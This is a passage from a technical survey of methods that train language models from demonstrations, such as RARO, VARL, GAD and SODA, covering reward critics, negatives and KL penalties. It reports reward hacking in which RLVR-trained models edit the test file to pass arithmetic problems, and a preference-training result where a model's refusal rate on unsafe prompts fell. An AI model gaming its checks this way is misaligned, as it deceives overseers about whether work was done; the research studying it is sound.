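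### Learning to reason from answers alone

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their answer, but most demonstrations contain only the answer. For a question x, a chain of thought z and an answer y, the probability of a demonstrated answer is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z, y | x), summed over every possible z

SFT on the full likelihood would require this sum, which is far too large to compute, so SFT is impractical here even though it is still equivalent in principle to the two-level problem. A reward on the answer avoids the sum, because the policy can sample a chain of thought, give an answer and receive a score for that answer.

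Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, build on this idea with a method called RARO. Their reward model, the critic, also writes out its reasoning before labelling an answer. In the simplest version, it labels a single answer "expert" or "policy", and the reward is the probability of the label "expert". Since a probability cannot exceed one, this keeps the linear objective of Li and colleagues' Lemma 3.1 bounded. Raising that probability for demonstrations and lowering it for samples means making the correct label more likely in both cases, so the critic can also be trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct label.

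This version trained poorly, so RARO uses a "relativistic" critic, which sees the expert's answer and the policy's answer together and has to pick out the expert's. It may also declare a tie. The rewards are as follows:

| Critic's verdict | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

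A critic that picks correctly with probability p gets an average reward of p, so declaring a tie gives it a higher reward whenever p is below 0.55. By the density-ratio result, an ideal critic's p falls below 0.55 when the log-ratio scores of the two answers differ by less than 0.20. If the policy matches the expert, the critic always declares a tie, every answer gets a reward of 0.6, and the policy stops changing. Without the tie option, the critic would have to pick at random, and the policy would train on random rewards. In practice, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70%.

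One language model serves as both the policy and the critic, and half of the critic's training pairs come from a buffer of past answers. Cai and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation because they found that it introduced bias.

The RARO experiments used Qwen2.5 models on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and the demonstrations are solutions by GPT-5. DeepMath contains about 103,000 mathematics problems with known answers. For poetry, the demonstrations are about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation. GPT-5 wrote the prompts for these and judged whether the model's poem or the original was better. One baseline ran up to three rounds of DPO, with the expert's answer as the preferred response and the policy's as the rejected one, which is close to SPIN. The table also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards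 (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer.

| | Countdown accuracy, 1.5B (%) | DeepMath accuracy, 7B (%) | Poetry win rate, 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| SFT | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Repeated DPO, best round | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| RLVR | 57.7 | 66.2 | not applicable |

The standard errors are about 1.6 points for Countdown, 2 for DeepMath and up to 2.6 for poetry, so RARO's lead over SFT at these sizes is much larger than sampling noise. The strongest baseline without a verifier on DeepMath, which rewards a chain of thought for making the expert's answer more likely, reached 49.3%. RARO beat it by 8.2 points with the 7B model but by only 3.6 with the 1.5B model, and the smaller lead could be due to chance.

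The repeated DPO baseline provides a rare direct comparison between the two families of methods on the same demonstrations. The log-ratio reward did no better than SFT on any of the three tasks, while the separate critic did much better. This fits the argument that a method can benefit from a generation–verification gap only if its reward model is separate from its policy. But the methods also differ in that DPO started from an SFT model that answers directly, whereas RARO's policy reasons first.

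On Countdown, RARO's advantage over SFT depended on how many tokens it could use for reasoning. RARO scored 33.1% with at most 256 tokens, matched SFT at 512, and reached 61.3% at 4,096, while SFT stayed at 40.7% throughout. Imitating reasoning did not produce the same gain. SFT on explanations that the starting model had written for the expert's answers reached only 12.5%.

### What the critic can see

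Cai and colleagues discarded DeepMath's worked solutions and kept only the final answers, so the expert's answer is always right and usually short. A critic shown both the expert's and the policy's answers can easily check whether they match. If they do, the critic's best verdict is a tie, and the policy receives a reward of 0.6. If they don't, the policy is rewarded only if the critic picks its answer as the expert's or returns a tie. The reward is therefore close to that from checking against an answer key, except that the critic must infer which answer is the key. When the critic judged one answer at a time, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 41.3% to 36.9%, close to SFT's 35.7%.

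The critic did, however, learn something about correctness. After training, Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem and used the critic to judge a knockout tournament among them, with no expert answer to compare against. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4% for the 7B model on DeepMath, and from 54.4% to 75.0% on Countdown. The SFT model gained nothing from a tournament on DeepMath.

In another ablation, the critic declared a tie for every pair without its own reasoning, and accuracy was 35.9%. Removing the buffer had a similar effect, with accuracy at 35.4%. Accuracy was 39.4% with separate models for the two roles and 38.6% without the tie option. The standard errors are 1.9 points, so the last two results don't establish that a shared model and the tie option are essential, although Cai and colleagues conclude that all the components are.

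Poetry is the only one of the three tasks with no answer to check, which is the setting RARO was designed for. Its win rate of 25% is four times that of SFT, but a perfect imitation of the poets would win half the time. The rewards of the policy and the critic oscillated during these runs, which Cai and colleagues compare to the instability of generative adversarial networks, where a strong discriminator can rely on temporary quirks. The lower tie reward of 0.5 for poetry may also have contributed, because at that value the critic gains nothing by declaring a tie instead of guessing at random.

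Sharing one model keeps the training time added by the critic modest. A RARO training step took 15% longer than an RLVR step on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps than RLVR to reach a similar accuracy, since the critic must first learn to recognise a good answer.

### Combining demonstrations with a verifier

When a program can check part of a response's quality, the reward model only needs to score the rest. VARL, the method in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), multiplies the two signals. A response that fails the check gets a reward of zero, and one that passes gets a reward of D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration.

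The discriminator trains only on policy samples that pass the check. Its scores for failed responses are never used to train the policy, and without this filter it could distinguish samples from demonstrations by obvious mistakes alone. As in generative adversarial networks, the ideal D is π_E / (π_E + π), where π is the policy's distribution over passing responses. When this distribution matches the demonstrations, D is 1/2 for every passing response and no longer provides an imitation signal. Passing responses still receive a higher reward than failing ones, so training continues to improve correctness.

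Damani and colleagues took several precautions against instability. They drew half of the discriminator's negatives from a buffer of recent passing samples and half from one holding a roughly uniform selection of all passing samples since the start of training. They paused the discriminator's updates while its accuracy on the latest batch was 80% or higher, so that it wouldn't improve much faster than the policy. When given whole stories, the discriminator relied on length, and the policy's story length swung up and down, so they instead gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model.

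They tested the method on three tasks:

- **Bug fixing.** A 7B model learned from 22,000 human corrections to Python programs. VARL raised the share of programs that pass their tests from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as human ones. RLVR was about as accurate but tended to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to.
- **Stories.** An 8B model learned from 25,000 stories on Reddit, with a language model's preference in place of a program's check. VARL's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, according to GPT-5.5, which had no part in training. RLVR's was slightly higher, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.
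- **Arithmetic with a flawed check.** A 3B model could pass by editing the test file instead of solving the problem. RLVR learned to do this almost every time. VARL solved 60% of the problems properly, up from 20%, and cheated in about 1% of its responses.

The last result is notable because 10% of the demonstrations also cheated. VARL's policy began to cheat more often around the 30th training step, but the rate quickly fell again. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator had learned to treat cheating as a sign that a response was generated. The density ratio supports this explanation. When 10% of the demonstrations and 50% of the policy's passing responses cheat, an ideal discriminator gives cheating responses an average D of 0.17 and honest ones 0.64. The ratio would favour cheating if the policy cheated less often than the demonstrations, so the protection depends on how often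 the demonstrations cheat.

A simpler way to combine the two sources is SFT followed by RLVR with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. This failed on the arithmetic task, where the model cheated in more than 96% of its responses at all three KL coefficients (0, 0.001 and 0.01). Damani and colleagues attribute the failure to the penalty acting on individual tokens, while cheating is a property of the whole response. A simpler explanation may be that the coefficients were too small. With a reward of 1 for passing and β = 0.01, the optimal policy multiplies the SFT model's odds of passing by e¹⁰⁰. On a problem the model can't solve, this would outweigh almost any preference the SFT model had for failing honestly over cheating.

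Damani and colleagues also trained the policy on the discriminator's reward alone, as in GAD and RARO. The policy stayed close to the demonstrations in style but did not become more accurate at fixing bugs, and it made no meaningful progress on the arithmetic task. RARO improved accuracy without a verifier, but its critic generates reasoning before giving a verdict and receives the expert's answer for comparison. VARL's discriminator has neither feature, and removing either one from RARO eliminated most of its advantage over SFT. The two papers use different tasks and models, so the comparison is only partial, but it suggests that a simple discriminator learns to recognise the style of demonstrations much more readily than their correctness.

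### Adding human preference pairs

*Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (2025), by a group that overlaps with Li and colleagues, trains one reward model on both demonstrations and human preference pairs. The upper level of the two-level problem becomes a weighted sum of the log-likelihood of the demonstrations and the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of the preference pairs, while the policy still maximises the reward under a KL penalty. The gradient for the reward then has one term that raises the reward of demonstrations relative to the policy's samples, and another that raises the reward of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

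As the policy improves and its samples come to resemble the demonstrations, the contrast between them fades, but the preference pairs don't depend on the policy and continue to shape the reward. The pairs can also correct a reward model that has learned to reward an incidental feature of the demonstrations, such as their length, provided that the annotators didn't share the same bias. However, the policy is then no longer trained to match the expert distribution alone. If annotators prefer something that the expert rarely does, the relative weight of the two terms determines how far the policy follows the annotators.

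## Which samples serve as negatives, and what penalising them does

The negatives in these methods are fresh samples from the current policy, samples from an earlier version of it or from a buffer, or, in a few experiments, another model's responses. The source matters because probabilities sum to one. The probability a penalised response loses is divided unevenly among other responses.

### How one penalty moves the other responses

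A softmax turns logits z into probabilities, with πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating log π_k with respect to the logits gives 1 − π_k for response k itself and −πⱼ for every other response j. A gradient step of size η that lowers log π_k therefore changes the logits by

−η(1 − π_k) for response k, and +ηπⱼ for every other response j

All the other logits rise, but those of likely responses rise most, so an unlikely response can lose probability even though nothing penalises it. The table shows a single step with η = 1 for four responses.

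| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| After penalising the third | 0.705 | 0.261 | 0.021 | 0.013 |
| After penalising the first | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.095 | 0.022 |

Penalising the third response lowers its probability by only 0.059, but the first response gains 0.105. The rest of that gain comes from the second and fourth responses. Penalising the first response frees much more probability, and the other three responses all gain.

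When a small step penalises response k, another response j gains probability if πⱼ + π_k is greater than the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.457 here. If the third response is the negative, only the first gains. If the first is the negative, every other response gains, because the first response's probability of 0.6 is already above 0.457.

Repeating the penalty makes the difference larger. After five steps against the third response, the first has a probability of 0.975, and the second has fallen from 0.30 to 0.024. Most of this change happens when the third response's probability is already almost zero. Its logit still falls by nearly 1 at each step, and the other logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, which concentrates the distribution on the most likely response.

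Fresh negatives behave differently because the policy samples each response in proportion to its probability. Averaged over the policy's possible samples, the probabilities after one step are 0.577, 0.325, 0.079 and 0.019, close to where they started. This follows from the zero-mean identity, and the small remaining change comes from the large step size. The effects of foreign or stale negatives don't average out, because they keep penalising responses that the policy would rarely produce.

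A language model applies the softmax at each token rather than over whole responses, so penalising a response changes the next-token distribution at every position. The penalty sharpens the distribution most at tokens that are very unlikely under the policy, and text by another writer usually contains at least a few of these.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this concentration of probability the squeezing effect. They analysed how a single training step on one response changes the probabilities of others. In off-policy DPO, the policy did not write the responses in the training pairs, and training for too long is known to make even the preferred responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the squeezing effect. They also use this analysis to explain the advantage of on-policy DPO.

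However, a freshly sampled negative becomes less likely as training penalises it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in DPO, where this drop in probability strengthens the squeezing effect of each further penalty. SPIN and IRFT reuse one batch of samples for many gradient steps, so by the end of a round they may be penalising responses that the current policy would almost never generate.

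The log-sigmoid loss offers some protection, because its multiplier σ(−β × gap) shrinks as the gap between the two log-ratios grows. At β = 0.1, however, it shrinks slowly. When the gap reaches 10, training has raised the odds of the demonstration relative to the sample by a factor of 22,000, but the multiplier has only dropped from 0.50 to 0.27. The multiplier depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference, not on how likely the response is, so a foreign response with a log-probability of −300 starts with the same weight as a fresh one at −80.

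*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for vision-language models. It traces the squeezing effect to "easy negatives", where the loss is already small but the multiplier does not shrink the rejected response's gradient enough. It therefore attributes the problem to the unregulated gradient rather than to preference optimisation itself.

Concentrating probability on the policy's most likely response can help if that response is good, because it removes worse alternatives, but it makes a mistake more certain if the response is wrong. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) groups on-policy sampling and negative gradients together as mode-seeking methods, which have this effect, and recommends training on the policy's own imperfect responses.

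### When the demonstration loses probability

The softmax example only penalises a response, whereas contrastive methods also train the model towards the demonstration at the same time. Suppose both responses are single tokens and training can adjust each logit freely. The two gradients then cancel except on the logits of the two responses. The demonstration's logit rises by η, the negative's falls by η, and the others stay the same, so the demonstration's probability always rises. In this setting, squeezing in a single softmax can't explain a fall in the demonstration's probability.

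Real networks depart from it in two ways. First, a long negative soon diverges from the demonstration. Its later tokens then follow different prefixes, where no demonstrated token offsets the penalty, and the effects of that penalty can spread to the demonstration's prefixes through shared parameters. Second, the network can't set the logits independently, even for a single token, because it computes them all from one internal vector.

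Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, isolated this second cause. They use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the loss is also falling. Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, many training examples or long responses. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models for an epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

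| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | No, Never, Maybe |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes (lower case) |

The shift in the last row is harmless because the probability went to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, some of the probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning. The effect also appeared in base models without SFT and with a different preference loss.

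The explanation is that training on a pair moves the model's hidden vector, which summarises the text so far, in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its vector with the hidden vector, so any token that lies in that direction gains. Suppose the two coordinates of a token's vector stand for how negative and how informal it is, with No at (1, 1), Never at (2, 0) and Yes at (−1, 1). Preferring No over Never moves the hidden vector by (−1, 1), which leaves the logit of No unchanged, lowers that of Never by 2 and raises that of Yes by 2. Probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10 for No, Never and Yes would become 0.53, 0.004 and 0.46. The loss has fallen because No is now 126 times as likely as Never, up from 17, but the model has also become much more likely to answer Yes.

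For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It is the inner product of the preferred and dispreferred responses' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared norm of the preferred response's sum. A high score predicts displacement. In two standard preference datasets, CHES identified the pairs that contributed most to it, while other similarity measures did not.

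In a practical test on safety, Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of such prompts, fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

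These pairs carried preference labels, but the mechanism doesn't depend on where the labels come from. Wang, Chen and colleagues also saw the demonstrations lose probability in SPIN's first iteration, though they did not test whether similarity was the cause. The squeezing effect is a reason to use negatives that are likely under the current policy, which means fresh samples. But as the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations, its fresh samples become more like them, and similar pairs cause displacement. Filtering out similar pairs would leave less and less to train on as the policy improved.

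It is also uncertain how much of DPO's benefit comes from its negatives. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into the part that raises preferred responses and the part that lowers rejected ones, and measures how much each moves the model towards its final state. Within the training distribution, the positive part accounted for most of the movement, and the negative part had no clear effect of its own. Outside it, the positive part contributed more early in training and the negative part contributed more later. The paper suggests that negatives may be one reason why DPO generalises better than SFT.

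### A reward model that never sees new negatives

When a separate reward model does the scoring, training on a negative lowers the score of that response and does not directly change the policy's probabilities. GRPO still lowers the probability of some responses, but only of the policy's own fresh samples with below-average rewards, so old negatives are less likely to cause squeezing. However, the reward model's scores are reliable only for the kinds of response it has seen, so a model trained on old negatives may misjudge the policy's newer responses.

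Ye and colleagues tested this by freezing the discriminator in GAD. They trained the student for one epoch of SFT, then held it fixed while they trained the discriminator on its responses for two epochs. They then used the frozen discriminator as the student's reward. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, whereas the teacher's averaged 329 on the main test prompts. When they instead updated the discriminator at every step, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

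The density-ratio result helps explain the failure. The ideal score compares how often a response appears among the teacher's outputs and among the negatives, so it is undefined for a response that appears in neither. After SFT, the student's responses were about as long as the teacher's, and the discriminator would have seen few very long responses from either. Its training therefore did not determine how to score them. Reinforcement learning then moved the student into a region where the score happened to be high. The KL penalty did not prevent this, presumably because its coefficient was only 0.001, the value that Ye and colleagues give for GAD.

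The test compares only a discriminator that never changes with one that changes at every step, so it doesn't show how often updates are needed. Updating at every step also didn't bring response lengths down to the teacher's. On the Dolly prompts, the 7B student averaged 225 tokens and the teacher averaged 149.

### Stored negatives

If a discriminator trains only on the student's newest samples, a mistake the student stops making for a while disappears from the training data, and the discriminator may stop penalising it. Ma and colleagues propose also training the discriminator on older comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, the teacher's response and a student's response. They draw half of each discriminator batch from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons. The batch size stays the same, so stored comparisons replace fresh ones. The student still trains only on its own fresh responses.

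In their example, there are two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time. With only fresh negatives, the ideal score for A is higher than that for B by log 16, or 2.77. If recent versions of the student gave A half the time, an even mixture of fresh and stored negatives is 35% A, and the difference falls to log 7.43, or 2.01. Mixing in stored negatives therefore makes the reward react less to a temporary swing in the student's behaviour.

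But GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels this change when there are only two kinds of response. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that stored negatives matter only if they change the order or relative spacing of the scores, which requires at least three different rewards in a group.

Stored negatives also introduce a bias. Suppose the student has reached the teacher's 80%, but the pool still contains A and B equally often. The ideal score for A is then 0.77 higher than for B, so training pushes the student past the teacher. If the pool never changed, this difference in scores would disappear only if the student gave A 110% of the time, which is impossible. The pool's short memory limits the bias. Its "persistent" negatives last for only about 16 of the run's 748 training steps (about 2%), so its contents follow the student closely.

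The paper's error bound compares this bias with a possible reduction in noise. It assumes that a reward learned from fresh negatives is correct on average, that adding stored negatives reduces the variance of the learned reward by at least some amount Δ, and that the squared bias they introduce is smaller than Δ. The mean squared error then falls by at least Δ minus the squared bias. This follows immediately from the assumptions, so the bound is useful in practice only if they hold. Adding stored negatives is not guaranteed to reduce the variance, because the number of comparisons per batch stays the same.

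The experiments repeated GAD's setup with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and two student models, and used three language models as judges. Scores are averages over four prompt sets, on the same scale as the GAD experiments.

| Student | Judge | SFT | GAD | With stored negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
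| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Stored negatives improved on GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points, about as much on average as GAD improved on SFT. They scored higher than GAD in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, but these are not independent tests, because the judges rated the same responses. Ma and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds per student, with paired runs starting from the same warmed-up checkpoint. This is better evidence than the single runs common in this literature, although three seeds are too few to estimate the variation between runs precisely.

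The cause of the gain is uncertain. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy on fresh pairs fell below chance six times with GAD and once with stored negatives, out of 748 measurements each. These drops seem too rare to explain a difference of 1 to 2 points. Average accuracy was nearly the same, at 89% and 90%, so both discriminators could usually distinguish the student's responses from the teacher's. When the two final discriminators scored the same responses, their rankings within each group had an average correlation of 0.80, so they had learned similar but not identical rewards. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the difference in rewards caused the improvement.

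Other methods keep negatives for longer. Damani and colleagues keep one buffer of samples going back to the start of training, and removing RARO's buffer eliminated most of that method's lead over SFT. No experiment has compared keeping negatives for short and long periods in the same setup, so the best age for stored negatives is unknown.

### One set of negatives for the whole run

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind SPIN) goes furthest in the other direction and samples only once. Before any training, the student writes one response to each of about 192,000 prompts. It is then trained with SFT on the teacher's responses, followed by one epoch of DPO (β = 0.1) that prefers the teacher's response to the student's original one. The reference policy is the student after SFT. Because the negatives were sampled before SFT, they are already stale when DPO begins.

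Generating them took under 30 minutes on four GPUs. Training a 7B student on eight H100 GPUs took about 4 hours and 36.6 GB of memory per GPU with SODA, compared with about 40 hours and 50.4 GB with GAD. These scores are averages over the same four sets of prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher averaged 50.3.

| Student | SFT | GAD | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
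| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.5 | 48.7 | 49.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7 | 49.7 | 51.3 |

SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of the 16 combinations of student and prompt set. But Xiwen Chen and colleagues copied the SFT and GAD scores from Ye and colleagues' GAD paper, which used a different evaluation setup. Chen and colleagues always took the most likely next token, while Ye and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which adds randomness and may lower scores. Chen and colleagues also averaged the judge's scores over both orders of presentation. These differences could matter because SODA's average lead is only 0.9 points. The finding that SODA needs much less compute is more secure.

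The comparisons within SODA are better controlled. They changed only the negatives, and the table gives scores on the LMSYS prompts.

| Source of the negatives | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original student | 49.2 | 49.1 |
| Student resampled at step 100 | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Student resampled at step 200 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Original model from the other family | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| Deliberately poor GPT-4o-mini responses | 47.7 | 46.9 |

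Foreign negatives did worse than the student's own, which is consistent with the softmax argument. The result could be explained equally well by truncated or unfamiliar text being so easy to recognise that the student learns little from rejecting it. The resampling results go against the softmax argument. Newer samples are more likely under the current policy, yet they lowered the score, and later ones lowered it more.

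Xiwen Chen and colleagues explain that newer samples are closer to the teacher's in quality, which leaves less to correct. The DPO optimum makes this more precise. With negatives from the original student π₀ and the SFT model π_SFT as the reference, the exact minimum of the loss is

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · (π_E(y | x)/π₀(y | x))^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, this raises the ratio of teacher to original student to the tenth power. Suppose the teacher does something in 60% of its responses, the original student does it in 50%, and SFT has already brought the student to 60%. At the minimum of the loss, the trained student would do it 99% of the time. If the negatives came from a student that already matched the teacher, the ratio would be one and the trained student would stay at 60%. One epoch of training presumably stops well short of the minimum, but it still moves the student towards it.

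On this reading, old negatives help because they make the student exaggerate what distinguishes the teacher from the original student. That would explain why two of the SODA students scored above their own teacher, which accurate imitation would not produce. Exaggeration would improve answers if the exaggerated trait were thoroughness but not if it were a liking for long lists, though the judge might reward that too.

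SODA explicitly assumes that the teacher's responses are almost always better than the original student's. Xiwen Chen and colleagues expect this to fail for students of around 72 billion parameters or more, but the scores raise doubts at much smaller sizes. On the Vicuna prompts, GPT-4o scored the untrained 7B Qwen student at 49.1 and the teacher at 49.9. With averages this close, the student's responses are probably better for many prompts, and DPO then trains the student to avoid those responses.

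### Comparing with the current student in words

The SODA results suggest that up-to-date negatives are unnecessary, at least for chat. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, found that they help somewhat in mathematics. Their method, ROPD, has no trained discriminator. The teacher, GPT-5.2, reads four of its own solutions alongside eight by the current student and writes a list of weighted criteria that target what the student's solutions lack. It then checks each student solution against the list without being told which model wrote it. The reward for GRPO is the weighted share of criteria that the solution meets.

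The student, Qwen3-4B, initially scored 24.2% on AIME24, a set of competition problems. ROPD raised its accuracy to 65.0%, while GAD reached only 27.5% with the same training problems. The gap is weak evidence about negatives, because ROPD uses a frontier model as its judge. Accuracy already reached 62.5% when the teacher just gave each solution an overall score.

Hong and colleagues then varied what the teacher was given when writing the criteria. Accuracy on AIME24 was 60.8% with the problem alone, 61.4% with the teacher's own solutions added, 62.3% with the student's added instead, and 65.0% with both. The 3.6-point gain from adding the student's current solutions to the teacher's could be noise, because AIME24 has only 30 problems. Giving the teacher one of its own solutions instead of four had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 47.1%. A single solution can lead to criteria that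 penalise other valid approaches. Most methods in this literature also have only one demonstration per prompt, which may hurt them more than using old negatives does.

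## What the KL term does to the solution

Most of the methods described so far penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. If the reward is fixed, the closed-form policy shows exactly what this penalty does. If the reward is learned from demonstrations, the effect of the same KL coefficient can be large, small or zero, depending on the loss that trains the reward.

### The best policy for a fixed reward

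Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because variety doesn't raise expected reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, any split of the probability among them is optimal, so the objective doesn't determine a unique policy.

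The negative KL divergence, −KL(π ‖ π_ref), equals the policy's entropy plus the average of log π_ref(y) over the policy's samples. The entropy term favours spreading probability across responses, and the second term favours responses that the reference policy gives often. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this decomposition to show that the penalised objective is strictly concave when the number of possible actions is finite. The objective therefore has a single best policy, which gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce.

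In the three-response example from Li and colleagues, the reference policy is uniform, y₃ is the only demonstration, and the fitted reward is R for y₃ and 0 for the other two. The table shows the best policy at several values of R/β, along with its KL divergence in nats.

| R/β | Probability of y₃ | Probability of y₁ and of y₂ | KL(π ‖ π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.12 |
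| 2 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | 1.10 |

Going from 2 to 5 adds 0.2 to the probability of y₃ and more than doubles the divergence. Beyond that, the policy can change little, because a policy over three responses can diverge from the uniform one by at most log 3, or 1.10 nats.

Multiplying every reward and β by the same number leaves the best policy unchanged, so whether a coefficient of 0.1 is strong or weak depends on the scale of the rewards. With β = 0.1, the row for R/β = 1 applies if R is 0.1, and the last row applies if R is 1. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so on the original scale of the rewards, the coefficient is β times that standard deviation. The penalty therefore weakens as a discriminator's scores for a group move closer together.

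### Responses that the reference policy never gives

Under the penalty, the best policy never produces a response that the reference policy never gives. Log-ratio methods such as DPO do not guarantee this, because they evaluate the policy only on the responses in the training pairs. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ half the time each and never produces y₃. The only training pair prefers y₁ to y₂. RLHF puts all the probability on y₁, since a single pair lets the fitted reward difference grow without limit. The DPO loss is minimised whenever y₂ has probability zero and y₁ has a positive probability. A policy that gives y₃ 99% of the time and y₁ 1% of the time therefore also minimises the loss, although the data contain no information about y₃.

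Zeng and colleagues conclude that DPO is unsuitable when the preference data cover the possible responses poorly. SPIN is less exposed to this problem because, if one iteration moved probability to y₃, the next would sample y₃ and use it as a negative. SODA samples only once, so it has no such correction.

A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so for language models the relevant case is a very small reference probability. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined the corresponding case in continuous control. It fixed the reference policy's mean actions to achieve 60% of optimal performance and varied the policy's variance. As the variance approached zero, the KL terms and gradients exploded, and training became unstable.

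The KL penalty is milder for text than for normally distributed actions. With normally distributed actions, the penalty for a given departure from the mean grows in proportion to one over the variance, whereas for a token it grows only with the logarithm of one over the token's probability under the reference policy. The penalty is about 14 nats for a token that the reference policy produces once in a million times, and about 28 nats for one that it produces once in a trillion times.

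### When the reward is learned

The three-response example exaggerates the influence of β, because its only demonstration always drives the fitted reward to its limit. Suppose instead that there are two responses, and the expert gives the first one 80% of the time while the reference policy gives it 20% of the time. With the linear loss and no limit on the reward, β has no effect. If the reward must lie between 0 and 1, the reward can change the log-odds by at most 1/β. Matching the expert requires a change of log 16, or 2.77, so the limit matters only when β is above 0.36.

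With the Bradley–Terry loss and fresh negatives, β does matter. Putting the ideal reward, log(π_E/π), into the closed-form policy shows that training can rest only at a policy that satisfies

π ∝ π_ref · (π_E/π)^(1/β)

Multiplying both sides by π^(1/β) and then raising them to the power β/(1+β) gives

π ∝ π_ref^(β/(1+β)) · π_E^(1/(1+β))

The policy's log-probabilities are, up to a constant, a weighted average of the reference policy's and the expert's. The reference policy has half the weight at β = 1, 9% at β = 0.1 and 0.1% at β = 0.001, the value used in GAD. The same policy minimises KL(π ‖ π_E) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref), so β sets the penalty for distance from the reference policy relative to the penalty for distance from the expert.

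The table gives the probability of the first response for each way of training the reward. In the last row, the reward model trains once on samples from the reference policy and then stays fixed.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear loss, unlimited reward | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Linear loss, reward between 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bradley–Terry loss, fresh negatives | 0.50 | 0.757 | 0.7996 |
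| Bradley–Terry loss, trained once | 0.80 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

These values assume unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any function. They are resting points that training may not reach. With the Bradley–Terry loss and a fixed reference policy, each complete round of the alternating scheme in the tutorial by Zeng and colleagues multiplies the log-odds difference from the resting point by −1/β. At β = 0.1, the first round raises the probability of the first response from 0.20 to almost 1, and the second lowers it to almost 0.

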